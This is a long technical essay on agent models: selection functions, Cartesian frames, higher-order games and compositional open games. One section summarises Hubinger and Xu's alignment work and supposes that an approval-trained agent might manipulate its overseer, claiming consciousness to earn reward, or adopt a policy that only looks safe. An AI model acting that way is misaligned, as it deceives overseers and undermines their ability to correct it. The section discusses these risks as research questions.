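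The uncertainty that ΔB represents does not remove the problem either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of facing this choice can have the same difficulty in the cases where it does face it. If the agent is uncertain about its own action, it avoids 0/0 but can make absurd forecasts. For example, an agent that almost always takes the left path might go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would associate going right with being insane, and might keep going left for that reason alone.

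Another repair is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict. This would help the coffee seller, who would sometimes go back to the market and learn how often it rains. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken routinely. Their example is someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a one-off theft, so stealing can look profitable as an experiment, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who stole habitually.

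Demski and Garrabrant agree that the right table is obvious from outside, where the person who describes the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else. That person can put different agents in the agent's place and compare the results, but an agent inside the universe cannot observe how its world depends on it. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because nobody can yet explain how people avoid the problem, not because they expect intelligent machines to be misled by their own predictions. Someone who knows she will take the ten may think she would take the five only if she were blind, but she still knows that the five is worth less.

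### Cartesian frames

An agent can also be separated from its world in several ways. Suppose two robots run the same program and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The context for one robot depends on whether its twin counts as part of the environment.

| Action | Twin cooperates regardless | Twin defects regardless | Twin does the same |
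|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the twin's action fixed, argmax returns "defect". If the robot's choice settles both actions, argmax returns "cooperate".

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a way to calculate with divisions of the world into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function A×E→W that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. It can be written as a matrix with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. Each column is then a context of type A→W. A selection function takes one column and returns a row, while a frame contains all the columns and no rule for choosing a row.

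Treated as one team, the two robots have a frame with four rows, one for each pair of actions, and a single column. Moving the twin's choice into the environment, which Garrabrant and colleagues call externalising, gives a single robot a frame with two rows and two columns. If the team instead commits to matching actions, two of its rows disappear and the last column of the table remains. The single robot and the committed team are both subagents of the original team. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can break every subagent relationship in their theory into a commitment followed by an externalisation.

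The type (A→B)→A cannot describe a changing boundary between agent and environment, because it fixes A and B from the start. The product of selection functions combines separate players into a larger one, but it cannot move a choice from the agent to the environment and back.

Frames can also describe the same situation in more or less detail. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate in four environments that offer different snacks. If the worlds record only the agent's enjoyment, and it enjoys apples and oranges equally, the four columns reduce to two, one where chocolate is available and one where it is not. Garrabrant and colleagues also treat identical rows as a single option. So if naming Ana or Ben never affects who wins the election, the pundit's two predictions count as one option unless the worlds also record what the pundit said.

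Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) uses the matrix to define an agent's inputs and outputs. An agent controls a set of worlds S if one of its rows lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. It observes S if, for any two rows, it also has a row that matches one of them in worlds inside S and the other in worlds outside S. For example, someone who sees the weather before leaving home has four options: take an umbrella always, never, only in rain or only in sunshine. She controls whether she has an umbrella and observes whether it is raining. Someone who cannot see the weather has only "always" and "never", so she does not observe whether it is raining.

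Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same set S if there is at least one possible environment. If the agent controls S, then in any column one row gives a world x inside S and another gives a world y outside it. If the agent also observed S, a third row would match the y row wherever the third row's entry is inside S, and the x row wherever it is outside. In this column, that entry cannot be inside S, because it would then equal y, which is outside, and it cannot be outside S, because it would then equal x, which is inside.

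In a frame, therefore, an agent that controls which bill it takes cannot make its choice depend on which bill it takes. The agent that searches for proofs about its own action comes close to doing so. But frames exclude the five-and-ten problem only by assumption, because they start with a set of options and a definite result for each, which Emmy lacks.

Frames also leave out what the agent wants. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and utility to later work, although assigning a probability to each column would give a distribution over contexts, Δ(A→W), like those described above. Since the theory takes the freedom to choose as given, it cannot identify which things in the world are agents. Swapping rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and the person with the umbrella is its environment.

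### Sorting goals by what they are about

Hubinger and Xu (2021), in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, divide the world into four parts: the environment's states, the agent's internal states, actions and observations. In each round the internal state determines an action, the action changes the environment, and the resulting observation changes the internal state. A goal can be about any of the four parts, or several.

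| What the goal is about | Example |
|---|---|
| the environment | an agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible |
| observations | an agent that would be satisfied with a good virtual reality |
| internal states | an agent that would put wires in its own brain |
| actions | a robot that only wants to twitch |

The set B in (A→B)→A could be any of these, and the type does not show which. Suppose one coffee seller wants money and another wants a high figure in her account book. They may go to the same places for years, but their choices may differ once the second seller realises she can write down any figure she likes.

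Hubinger and Xu also consider goals about the rule that turns internal states into actions. An agent that chooses each action for the approval it will get from a human overseer might try to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. Another agent might choose its whole rule according to how much the overseer approves of it. A plainly manipulative rule would get little approval, though they warn that the agent might adopt a rule that only looks safe. If I is the set of internal states and A the set of actions, this agent has the type ((I→A)→ℝ)→(I→A), which is still a selection function but chooses among rules instead of single actions.

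An observer can rarely tell from behaviour what kind of goal an agent has. Hubinger and Xu note that, for any agent, many kinds of utility function can be constructed to fit a list of what it would do in each situation. They suggest choosing the kind that gives the simplest description, but this does not settle the matter for a thermostat. Each sensor reading corresponds to one internal state, so a goal about readings is as simple as a goal about internal states.

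Hubinger and Xu did think that behaviour could exclude some kinds of goal. Suppose the environment is a single switch, and the agent always flips it although it could leave it alone. If the agent cared only about the switch's position, it would stop at the better one. A commenter objected that if every outcome has a utility of zero, all behaviour is optimal, so watching the agent excludes no goals unless one also knows which other behaviour the agent would accept. Hubinger and Xu conceded the point but replied that the argument still works if no two histories have the same utility. That condition may be plausible for a complicated utility function over a few possible observations, but it is much less plausible for a simple one over states of the world.

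The same problem arises when people train an agent. According to Hubinger and Xu, for any given reward, many different agents are optimal. If trainers reward an agent for actions that people approve of, it may come to value such actions, or to value situations in which people approve of what it does. Hubinger and Xu expect the result to depend largely on which solutions the training method tends to find, but they prove nothing about this. In a comment on *Selection Theorems*, Hubinger said that his post with Xu contained no selection theorems. Wentworth replied that it explained the type signatures of agents much better than he had.

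Hubinger and Xu also acknowledge that the boundary they draw around the agent is a feature of how we model the world, not of the world itself. An agent might discover this, as people did when they learned that they are made of atoms, and people carried on acting. But if an agent with a goal about its own rule came to regard itself as the whole universe, its goal would become a goal about the environment, and any safety advantage would disappear. One reader disagreed that boundaries are unreal, citing the researcher Andrew Critch, who defines a living system partly by a boundary, such as a cell membrane, that the system maintains and that approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world.

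Engineers can also build a boundary into an agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents based on language models as a learned core connected to separate software, which holds part of the control state and exchanges symbols with the core. Brains have no such split, because they make predictions within layers of feedback control that adjust to the consequences of action. According to the paper, the split makes these agents more modular and easier to govern, but it can also create bottlenecks.

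## Players with goals other than maximising: higher-order games

Two interacting agents of type (A→B)→A form a causal loop, because each one's action helps determine the other's context. Letting them move in turn breaks the loop, but players often have to act without seeing the others' moves, as judges do in a secret ballot. Higher-order game theory also covers these cases.

### The rules and the players

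In a simultaneous higher-order game with n players, player i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a selection function εᵢ: (Aᵢ→B)→P(Aᵢ), which we assume accepts at least one action in every context. An outcome function q: A₁×…×Aₙ→B maps each profile (a list of one action per player) to an outcome. Hedges and colleagues treat q as the rules and the selection functions as the players, so a modeller can put the same player into different games or replace one player without changing the rules. In an ordinary game, B consists of lists of payoffs, one for each player, and each player applies argmax to their own payoff.

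Now take a profile a and hold everyone's action fixed except player i's. The outcome then depends only on what player i does:

Uᵢ(a)(x) = q(a with player i's action replaced by x).

This function has type Aᵢ→B, so it is a context for player i, which Hedges and colleagues call a unilateral context. Suppose three judges vote for contestant A or B and the majority wins. If the other two have both voted for A, a judge's context sends both A and B to A. If they have split, it sends A to A and B to B. No context under majority rule sends A to B and B to A, but one would if the contestant with fewer votes won.

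A profile is a selection equilibrium if every player's action is acceptable in that player's own context:

aᵢ ∈ εᵢ(Uᵢ(a)) for every i.

Garrabrant's loop made sense only if it ended at the action where it began. Here, a given profile determines all the contexts, so the condition is either true or false of that profile. A game in which no profile satisfies the condition is no more paradoxical than an equation without a solution. However, the condition doesn't describe how the players arrive at a profile. When two players only want to choose the same side, both "left, left" and "right, right" satisfy it, and the definition doesn't determine which they choose.

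### Two kinds of equilibrium

One can also state the condition in terms of outcomes. Let φᵢ(p) be the set of outcomes that player i's acceptable actions lead to in the context p. A profile is a quantifier equilibrium if

q(a) ∈ φᵢ(Uᵢ(a)) for every i.

Each player then needs the outcome to be one that some acceptable action would have produced, even if the action they took was not acceptable.

Every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium. In a selection equilibrium a, each player's action aᵢ is acceptable, so its outcome Uᵢ(a)(aᵢ) belongs to φᵢ(Uᵢ(a)). This outcome is q(a), because replacing aᵢ with itself leaves a unchanged.

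The converse holds when all the selection functions are closed. In a quantifier equilibrium, each player i has some acceptable action that leads to q(a). The action aᵢ leads to the same outcome, so if the selection function is closed, aᵢ is acceptable too. Since argmax is closed, the two notions agree in ordinary games, where both reduce to Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action.

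### The beauty contest

Hedges and colleagues separate the two notions by adapting a newspaper contest described by John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Three judges vote for A or B, and the majority wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 want only to have voted for the winner, so the selection function for each is the fixed-point selector. Each judge faces one of three contexts.

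| The other two votes | What the judge's vote does | Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 or 3 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| both for A | nothing, A wins anyway | A or B | A |
| both for B | nothing, B wins anyway | A or B | B |
| one each | decides the winner | A | A or B |

There are eight profiles. ABB, for example, means that judge 1 votes for A and the others for B.

| Votes | Winner | Judge 1's vote acceptable | Judge 2's vote acceptable | Judge 3's vote acceptable | Selection equilibrium | Quantifier equilibrium |
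|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AAB | A | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| ABA | A | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| ABB | B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BAA | A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BAB | B | no | no | yes | no | no |
| BBA | B | no | yes | no | no | no |
| BBB | B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In AAA and BBB, no judge can change the result alone, so judge 1 is indifferent, and the other two have voted for the winner. In ABB and BAA, judges 2 and 3 outvote judge 1. Each of them has a deciding vote, and a deciding vote always goes to the winner. In BAB and BBA, judge 1 has the deciding vote and would do better to vote for A. The selection equilibria are the four profiles in which judges 2 and 3 vote alike.

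The quantifier condition also admits AAB and ABA. In AAB, judge 3 votes for B, and A wins whatever he does. He wants to vote for the winner, so his only acceptable vote is A. That vote would also lead to A winning, so the condition accepts the actual outcome even though he could have voted for the winner and did not. This happens because the quantifier takes into account only who won, while his goal concerns his own vote.

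The difference between quantifier and selection equilibria is larger with other judges. If all three want to vote for the winner, all eight profiles are quantifier equilibria, but only the unanimous ones, AAA and BBB, are selection equilibria. Hedges and colleagues also consider three "punks", who each want to be in the minority. All eight profiles are again quantifier equilibria, but the selection equilibria are the six in which one judge differs from the other two. Neither judge in the majority can get into the minority by switching, because whichever contestant either of them votes for wins.

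Hedges and colleagues write that their intuition had misled them, and that they noticed the difference only when a program that tried every profile listed the equilibria. In his thesis, *Towards compositional game theory*, Hedges argues that a modified solution concept suits goals of coordination and differentiation better than the one Escardó and Oliva used.

The selection condition gives odd results too. In BAA and BBB, judge 1 votes against the contestant he prefers, which Hedges and colleagues also call implausible. This happens because judge 1 is described as maximising over outcomes, so he doesn't care how he votes when his vote can't change the result. If he instead voted for A whenever he was indifferent, his selection function would no longer be closed, and only AAA and ABB would remain.

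### The same players under new rules

Suppose a wife and husband must each choose, without conferring, between the ballet and the football. Above all they want to be together, but she would prefer to be together at the ballet and he at the football. The outcome is a pair that records where each of them ends up. Hedges and colleagues build her selection function from two simpler ones. One accepts the actions that bring the couple together, and the other accepts those that get her to the ballet. She accepts the actions that satisfy both, if there are any, and otherwise those that bring the couple together. If no action brings them together, we can let her accept anything. His selection function is the same with football in place of ballet. There are two selection equilibria, one with both at the ballet and one with both at the football.

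Now suppose the husband promises to join her at the ballet if he finds himself alone at the football. This changes the outcome of one profile but leaves both selection functions the same. If he sets off for the football, she can get her favourite outcome by choosing the ballet, so she no longer accepts the football. Two of the four profiles are now equilibria, and in both the couple end up at the ballet, so his promise has ruled out the evening he wanted.

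These two players do maximise a utility on outcomes. Her utility can be 2 if they are together at the ballet, 1 if they are together at the football and 0 if they are apart, and his swaps the 2 and the 1. In this example selection functions make the players' goals easier to combine and reuse, but utilities could also describe them.

### When no profile passes

The earlier game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ is called matching pennies. Each player hides a coin showing heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match. One player always wants to switch, so there is no selection equilibrium. If the outcome records both coins, there is no quantifier equilibrium either, because a player's two actions then always lead to different outcomes, which makes the two equilibrium conditions agree.

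The usual remedy is to let players randomise. If each shows heads with probability ½, each wins half the time, and neither can change that by playing differently alone. John Nash proved that every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in such mixed strategies.

Hedges extended the theorem to players described by quantifiers. There must again be finitely many players and actions. Each player has a separate set of outcomes, which must form a real topological vector space. Roughly, this means that one can average outcomes and say when they get close to each other, as with numbers or lists of numbers. Each player's quantifier must also meet four conditions:

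- It accepts at least one outcome in every context.
- The outcomes it accepts in a context form a closed and convex set, so that any average of two acceptable outcomes is acceptable.
- It has a closed graph. If a series of contexts approaches p, and outcomes acceptable in those contexts approach b, then b is acceptable in p.
- Some selection function attains it.

The game then has a mixed-strategy quantifier equilibrium. The outcome of a mixed action is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes of ordinary actions. The quantifier uses the ordinary actions to determine which outcomes are acceptable, and the player is content if the average is one of them.

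The proof maps each mixed profile to the set of profiles in which every player responds acceptably to it. Attainment ensures that this set is non-empty, and the other conditions ensure that it is closed and convex and that the map has a closed graph. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg fixed-point theorem then guarantees a profile that is an acceptable response to itself. Unlike backward induction, the proof does not provide a way to compute this profile.

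The theorem covers some players whose goals can't be described by a utility on outcomes. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies gets 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and accepts any payoff within ½ of what heads would give him. This is satisficing with a threshold that depends on the context. If player 2 still maximises, the game now has an equilibrium without randomising, in which he shows heads and she shows tails. He loses every time, but he accepts the payoff because it is exactly what heads gives him.

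The theorem does not cover other players. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine accepts a price of 2 when the wines cost 1, 2 and slightly more than 2. He still accepts 2 as the highest price falls towards 2, but when it reaches 2 the second-highest price becomes 1, so the closed-graph condition fails. (With only two wines he takes the cheaper one, and the condition holds.) The theorem does not apply to judges 2 and 3 because A and B cannot be averaged. Coding them as 0 and 1 does not help, because a judge with a casting vote accepts both 0 and 1 but not ½. Even if the theorem did apply, it would guarantee only a quantifier equilibrium, a notion that admits AAB.

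Giving each player a separate set of outcomes matters for the proof. Putting everyone's payoffs in a single list and having each player maximise one entry gives the same equilibria, but the list can jump after a tiny change in the game. If player 1 is indifferent between two actions that give player 2 very different payoffs, the change can tip player 1 from one action to the other, so player 2's payoff jumps while player 1's barely moves.

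### Several rounds as a single choice

Hedges also turns a sequential game into a simultaneous one by having every player choose a complete strategy in advance. In the petrol game, the owner would decide beforehand which fuel to sell at each station. Hedges proves that every optimal strategy of the original game is a quantifier equilibrium of the new one, but the converse is false. Suppose the prices are 3 and 4 at station 1, and 5 and 6 at station 2. If the owner plans to sell the dearer fuel at station 1 and the cheaper one at station 2, the driver goes to station 1 and pays 4, and neither player can do better by changing plans alone. The owner's plan for station 2 is still a mistake, but it doesn't affect what the driver pays because the driver never goes there.

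Some games mix simultaneous and sequential play. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time within each round but can see all the earlier rounds. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) presents a program that searches for the equilibria of each round by brute force and links the rounds with the product of selection functions. Because later rounds count for less, enough opening rounds determine the total payoff as precisely as one likes, though never exactly. The program therefore looks for approximate equilibria, in which each player comes within a small margin of the best available payoff. Hedges calls the work experimental and says a full theoretical understanding is still lacking.

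### Compiling goals into payoffs

The 0-or-1 utility that fits any selection function also turns any higher-order game into an ordinary one, as Hedges and colleagues show. The players and their actions stay the same, and player i's payoff is

uᵢ(a) = 1 if aᵢ ∈ εᵢ(Uᵢ(a)), and 0 otherwise.

The Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the old one. If everyone gets 1, nobody can do better, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If player i gets 0, some other action is acceptable in player i's context. That context depends only on what the others do, so it stays the same when player i switches to that action, which raises player i's payoff to 1. The Nash equilibria are therefore the profiles in which everyone gets 1, and these are the selection equilibria by definition. For the beauty contest, the payoffs are the three middle columns of the table of profiles, with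 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

The stable profiles of a single game are no evidence about whether its players maximise anything, because maximising players with some set of payoffs would always have the same stable profiles.

Nash's original theorem also applies after compiling, so any compiled game with finitely many players and actions has a mixed equilibrium, even if one of the players is the diner. Hedges and colleagues give the example of three judges, one who wants A, one who wants B and one who wants to vote for the winner. The first two vote for their favourites, and the third, whose vote then decides the winner, can randomise with any probabilities.

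For infinite games the usual theory has no such general result. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number high enough to win almost every time, so there is no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) proved in *All Games Have Equilibria* that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if the probabilities need only be finitely additive. A player can then pick a whole number so that each particular number has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. Compiled payoffs are always 0 or 1, so the result covers every compiled game.

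The payoffs nevertheless contain less information than the selection functions. Judge 1 gets 1 in both AAA and BBB, so the compiled game doesn't show that he would rather A won. A payoff of 1 means only that he has no reason to change his vote.

The information lost in compiling affects behaviour once players randomise. Suppose the coffee seller takes £55 at the station and £70 at the market, but only £30 at the market if a rival sets up next to her. If the rival comes with probability 0.4, the seller averages 70 − 0.4 × 40 = £54 at the market, so the station is slightly better. The compiled game pays 1 for the best choice and 0 otherwise, so the market pays 1 when the rival stays away and the station pays 1 when he comes. The market therefore averages 0.6 and the station 0.4, and the compiled seller goes to the market. Compiling preserves every equilibrium in which no one randomises, but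 it discards the size of gains and losses.

Compiled payoffs also apply only to the game the modeller computed them for. When the husband promises to leave the football and join his wife, both players' payoffs change, although they still have the same goals.

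## Open games: building games from parts

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) builds games from reusable pieces instead of compiling a whole game into payoffs. Each piece is called an open game because it depends partly on what happens outside it. Its players may observe earlier events, and their payoffs may depend on what later players do. Joining two open games in sequence or side by side produces another open game.

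### Lenses

Information in a game flows forward, as moves affect later players, and backward, as later payoffs matter to the players who moved earlier. Open games represent both directions with lenses, a kind of two-way process from database theory.

Suppose a shop keeps a record of each customer's name and address. One lens goes from records to addresses. Its forward function looks up the address in a record. Its backward function takes the old record and a corrected address and returns the corrected record. It needs the old record because the address does not include the customer's name. Another lens goes from addresses to cities in the same way.

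Joining these lenses gives a lens from records to cities. To correct a customer's city, its backward function looks up the old address, puts the new city into it, and puts the updated address into the old record. The backward function therefore repeats the forward step from records to addresses, which is a problem if that step involves chance.

In a database, an address goes out and an address comes back. In a game, a move may go out and money come back, so the types can differ. A lens from (X, S) to (A, B) consists of two functions:

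forward: X → A

backward: X × B → S

Here X contains the inputs, A the outputs, B the feedback on the output and S the feedback on the input. Let 1 be a set with one element, which carries no information. A lens from (1, 1) to (X, S) is just an element of X, and a lens from (A, B) to (1, 1) is a function p: A → B, which is a context.

### The four parts of an open game

An open game from (X, S) to (A, B) has four parts. Ghani and colleagues write Y for A and R for B.

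| Part | Type | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| strategies | a set Σ | the plans open to the players inside the game |
| play | Σ × X → A | the move that a strategy makes after an observation |
| coplay | Σ × X × B → S | what goes back to earlier players once the outcome is known |
| best response | X × (A→B) → relations on Σ | which strategies are best responses to which, given an observation and a context |

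For each strategy, play and coplay together form a lens. Ghani and colleagues explain coplay with the example of someone who gives a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne. The friend observes the amount and buys a bottle, which the giver receives as the outcome of handing over the money. The friend's coplay function determines which bottle the giver receives.

The best-response relation on Σ is a set of pairs (σ, σ′). A pair belongs to it if each player's part of σ′ is acceptable to that player when all the others follow σ. An equilibrium is a strategy that is a best response to itself.

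Any player with a selection function ε: (A→B) → P(A) gives rise to a small open game, which Ghani and colleagues call a decision. It goes from (X, 1) to (A, B):

- The strategies are the functions from X to A, so each one fixes an action for every possible observation.
- Play applies the strategy to the observation, giving σ(x).
- Coplay returns nothing.
- σ′ is a best response to σ, given the observation x and the context p, if σ′(x) ∈ ε(p).

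The old strategy σ has no effect here because it represents what the other players do, and there are no other players. The selection function can be argmax, the fixed-point selector or the diner's rule for ordering wine.

### Joining games

Let G be an open game from (X, S) to (A, B), and H a later one from (A, B) to (A′, B′). H observes G's move, and G receives as its outcome whatever H passes back. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. Play runs G and then H, and coplay runs them in reverse.

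Best response takes more care. Suppose the joined game has the observation x and the context p: A′ → B′. From these, each part gets an observation and a context of its own. H observes G's move, P_G(σ, x), and keeps the context p. G keeps the observation x, but its context becomes

p′(a) = C_H(τ, a, p(P_H(τ, a))).

For each possible move a in G, τ determines the reply in H, the context p gives the outcome of that reply, and H's coplay turns this outcome into what G receives. The pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if, with these observations and contexts, σ′ is a best response to σ in G and τ′ is a best response to τ in H.

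When two open games are placed side by side, each keeps its own observation, and its context comes from holding the other's strategy fixed. If both games are decisions without observations, the equilibria of the combined game are exactly the selection equilibria.

Ghani and colleagues use this to build games without payoffs, by making each player's outcome the other player's move. Two players with the fixed-point selector then want to make the same move. If one instead accepts only moves that differ from the outcome, the game becomes matching pennies.

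Joining an open game to others changes its context, so its best-response part has to be a function defined for every observation and context, not a list of equilibria for a single observation and context.

### An entrant and an incumbent

A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, occupies. If the entrant stays out, it gets a payoff of 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives each firm −1, or accommodate, which gives each firm 1.

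The entrant's decision has no observation and two strategies, "out" and "in". The incumbent's decision takes the entrant's move as its observation and returns "fight" or "accommodate". Each firm maximises its own payoff.

The payoffs depend on both moves, but joining games in sequence passes the entrant's move only to the next game. A copy of the move therefore has to go directly to the payoff table. The copying step and the payoff table are themselves open games, each with a single strategy and no players. Together with the incumbent's decision, they form the incumbent's side of the game, an open game from ({out, in}, ℝ) to (1, 1). Its coplay returns the entrant's payoff.

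We can now join the entrant's side to the incumbent's. If the incumbent plans to fight, coplay gives the entrant the context "out leads to 0, in leads to −1". If it plans to accommodate, the context is "out leads to 0, in leads to 1". After entry, the incumbent gets −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so it accommodates. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever its plan, so either plan is a best response.

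| Entrant's move | Incumbent's plan if entry occurs | Entrant's best response | Incumbent's best plan | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out | fight | out | either | yes |
| out | accommodate | in | either | no |
| in | fight | out | accommodate | no |
| in | accommodate | in | accommodate | yes |

(The incumbent's strategy also includes a reply to "out", but this changes no payoff, so each row covers two strategies.)

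The joined game therefore returns every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame-perfect one. In the first row, the entrant stays out because of a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude such threats. The joined game still includes this equilibrium because the best-response rule checks the incumbent's plan only against the move the entrant actually makes.

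### Removing the empty threat

*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) adds an operator that tests a plan against every possible earlier move. It turns a game H and a set M of earlier moves into a new game, where a strategy consists of one strategy of H for each move in M. Such a strategy is an equilibrium only if each component is an equilibrium of H after the corresponding move. Applying the operator to the incumbent's game rules out the plan to fight, because fighting is a mistake after "in". The entrant then enters and the incumbent accommodates.

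In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2017) distinguishes between a game's equilibria without changing the game. He defines a state of an open game as a strategy together with a context in which that strategy is an equilibrium after every observation. When players move in turn and see all earlier moves, the Nash equilibria correspond to the states of the joined game, and the subgame-perfect equilibria correspond to those formed by joining states of the separate decisions.

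In the entry game, the joined game has no observation left to vary, so both equilibria are states. The plan to fight is not a state of the incumbent's part, because fighting is not the incumbent's best response after the entrant plays "in". So only the equilibrium of "in" and "accommodate" can be built from parts that are each stable on their own.

Hedges had earlier tried to build subgame perfection into the rule for joining games in sequence. That rule did not fit with joining games side by side, so it could not support the diagrams used to draw open games. His 2017 paper also adds a way of joining two games so that an earlier move determines which one is played, which lets a modeller leave out the incumbent's pointless reply when the entrant stays out. In his own entry game, both firms choose whether to fight after entry. The game has three Nash equilibria, one of them subgame-perfect.

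### Chance and hidden information

The original open games have no chance events, and every player knows all the payoffs. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) removes both restrictions. This takes more than letting the forward and backward functions of a lens return probability distributions, because a joined lens repeats a forward step on the way back. If that step involves a coin toss, the second toss may land differently, and a player could receive the payoff for a move that nobody made.

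Their solution is to run the forward step once and keep a hidden memory of what happened. For some set of memories Θ, the two functions become

forward: X → Δ(Θ × A)

backward: Θ × B → Δ(S)

where Δ again stands for probability distributions. Such a generalised lens is an optic. The surroundings change in a similar way. They now contain a hidden state, a joint distribution over that state and the observation, and a function that gives the outcome distribution for each hidden state and move. A player observes, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff.

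In one worked example, a player tosses a coin that lands on one side 75 per cent of the time, but she does not know which side. Someone secretly tosses another coin that favours the same side equally strongly, and she earns 1 if she guesses how it landed. If her coin shows heads, the probability that both coins favour heads is ¾. The secret coin then shows heads with probability ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝, so her best response is to guess heads.

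The same method applies to an entrant who is unsure about the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent enjoys fighting, and so fights, with probability r, and otherwise accommodates. The expected payoff from entry is then (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, so the entrant should enter when r is below ½.

### Repetition

Joining a game to itself does not give a proper second round, because players in the later copy cannot react to what happened in the earlier one. Ghani and colleagues solve this in their paper on repeated games with the operator that supplies a strategy for every earlier move. They define the infinitely repeated game as one round followed, for each possible result, by another copy of the whole repeated game. A strategy assigns a plan for the next round to every finite list of past moves.

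Repetition can create equilibria that a single round lacks. In the two robots' prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 5 for a lone defector, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Suppose the game is repeated, each round counts β times as much as the one before, and both players cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. A player who defects first gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later round, and those later losses total 2β/(1 − β). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when β is at least ½.

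Ghani and colleagues let a modeller use any payoff function on endless plays, rather than fixing a rule for adding up the rounds. However, their definition only requires each round's plan to be an equilibrium of that round, given how play will continue. Suppose a single player names 0 or 1 in every round and wins only if she names 1 infinitely often. Always naming 0 meets this requirement, because she still would not win if she changed any one round, although always naming 1 would win. This problem does not arise with discounted sums of bounded payoffs, where distant rounds hardly matter.

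Each of these extensions required considerable new theory. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) points out that the definition of an open game is not compositional, so even a small change to it meant proving all the results about joining games again. The paper gives a modular construction that requires checking a few local properties of the changed part.

### Software and uses

Researchers draw an open game as a box with wires. Forward wires carry observations and moves, and backward wires carry payoffs. Ghani and colleagues developed the theory alongside a prototype in Haskell, and planned an editor for the diagrams, a compiler and an engine that checks equilibria. According to *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), software can compile such diagrams directly, with a guarantee that joining well-formed games gives another well-formed game.

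The theory's developers want to model large systems that are impractical to write down as a single game. UKRI's *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling* describes a publicly funded British project whose aims include modelling a country's energy sector and corporate mergers to predict the effects of policy. Commercial work has concentrated on blockchains. According to the Foresight Institute, Hedges co-founded 20squares, which designs and models economic mechanisms for blockchains, and the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, a non-profit that develops open-source software.

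Hedges records a common complaint, which he considers reasonable, that the diagrams show who observes what but not what the equilibria are. Finding the equilibria still requires working out the best-response relation, which he calls tedious and error-prone by hand.

### Do the parts determine the whole?

The obvious objection to a compositional theory of games is that equilibria do not combine. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma even though it is not an equilibrium of any single round. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and therefore call the existence of a compositional model "somewhat surprising".

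The entry game shows that knowing the equilibria of the parts in one set of surroundings is not enough to find the equilibria of the whole. An incumbent that uses argmin instead of argmax prefers to fight. If the entrant has stayed out, both kinds of incumbent get 2 whatever they plan, so every plan is an equilibrium for either. But when each is joined to the same entrant, the maximising incumbent gives both equilibria in the table, while the minimising one gives only the equilibrium with "out" and "fight".

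Open games combine functions that give each part's best responses in every possible context, rather than combining equilibria. The two incumbents' functions differ when the observation is "in". Given these functions and each part's play and coplay, the rules for joining games exactly determine the best responses of the whole.

This is a sound reply, but it makes compositionality a weaker property than the word may suggest. Hedges's states show its limits. When players move in turn, one can assemble a subgame-perfect equilibrium from stable parts. When they move simultaneously, joining states of separate decisions gives only equilibria of games in which neither player's payoff depends on the other's move. Hedges writes that in any other simultaneous game, one has to find the Nash equilibrium as a whole and can then use it as part of something larger.

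The theory also does not by itself make equilibria easier to compute. A game with twenty players who each have two strategies has more than a million strategy profiles, however it is built. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues hope that algorithms can exploit the way a game is put together, but leave this to future work. *Composing games into complex institutions* calls the theory a "representational advance" and acknowledges that it overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory.

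### Where the agent is

In a single decision, the selection function describes what the player wants, and the set of strategies describes what she could do. Replacing the maximising incumbent with the minimising one changes the best-response part of the game but not the strategies, play or coplay, so an observer who saw only how one strategy plays out could not tell which incumbent was there.

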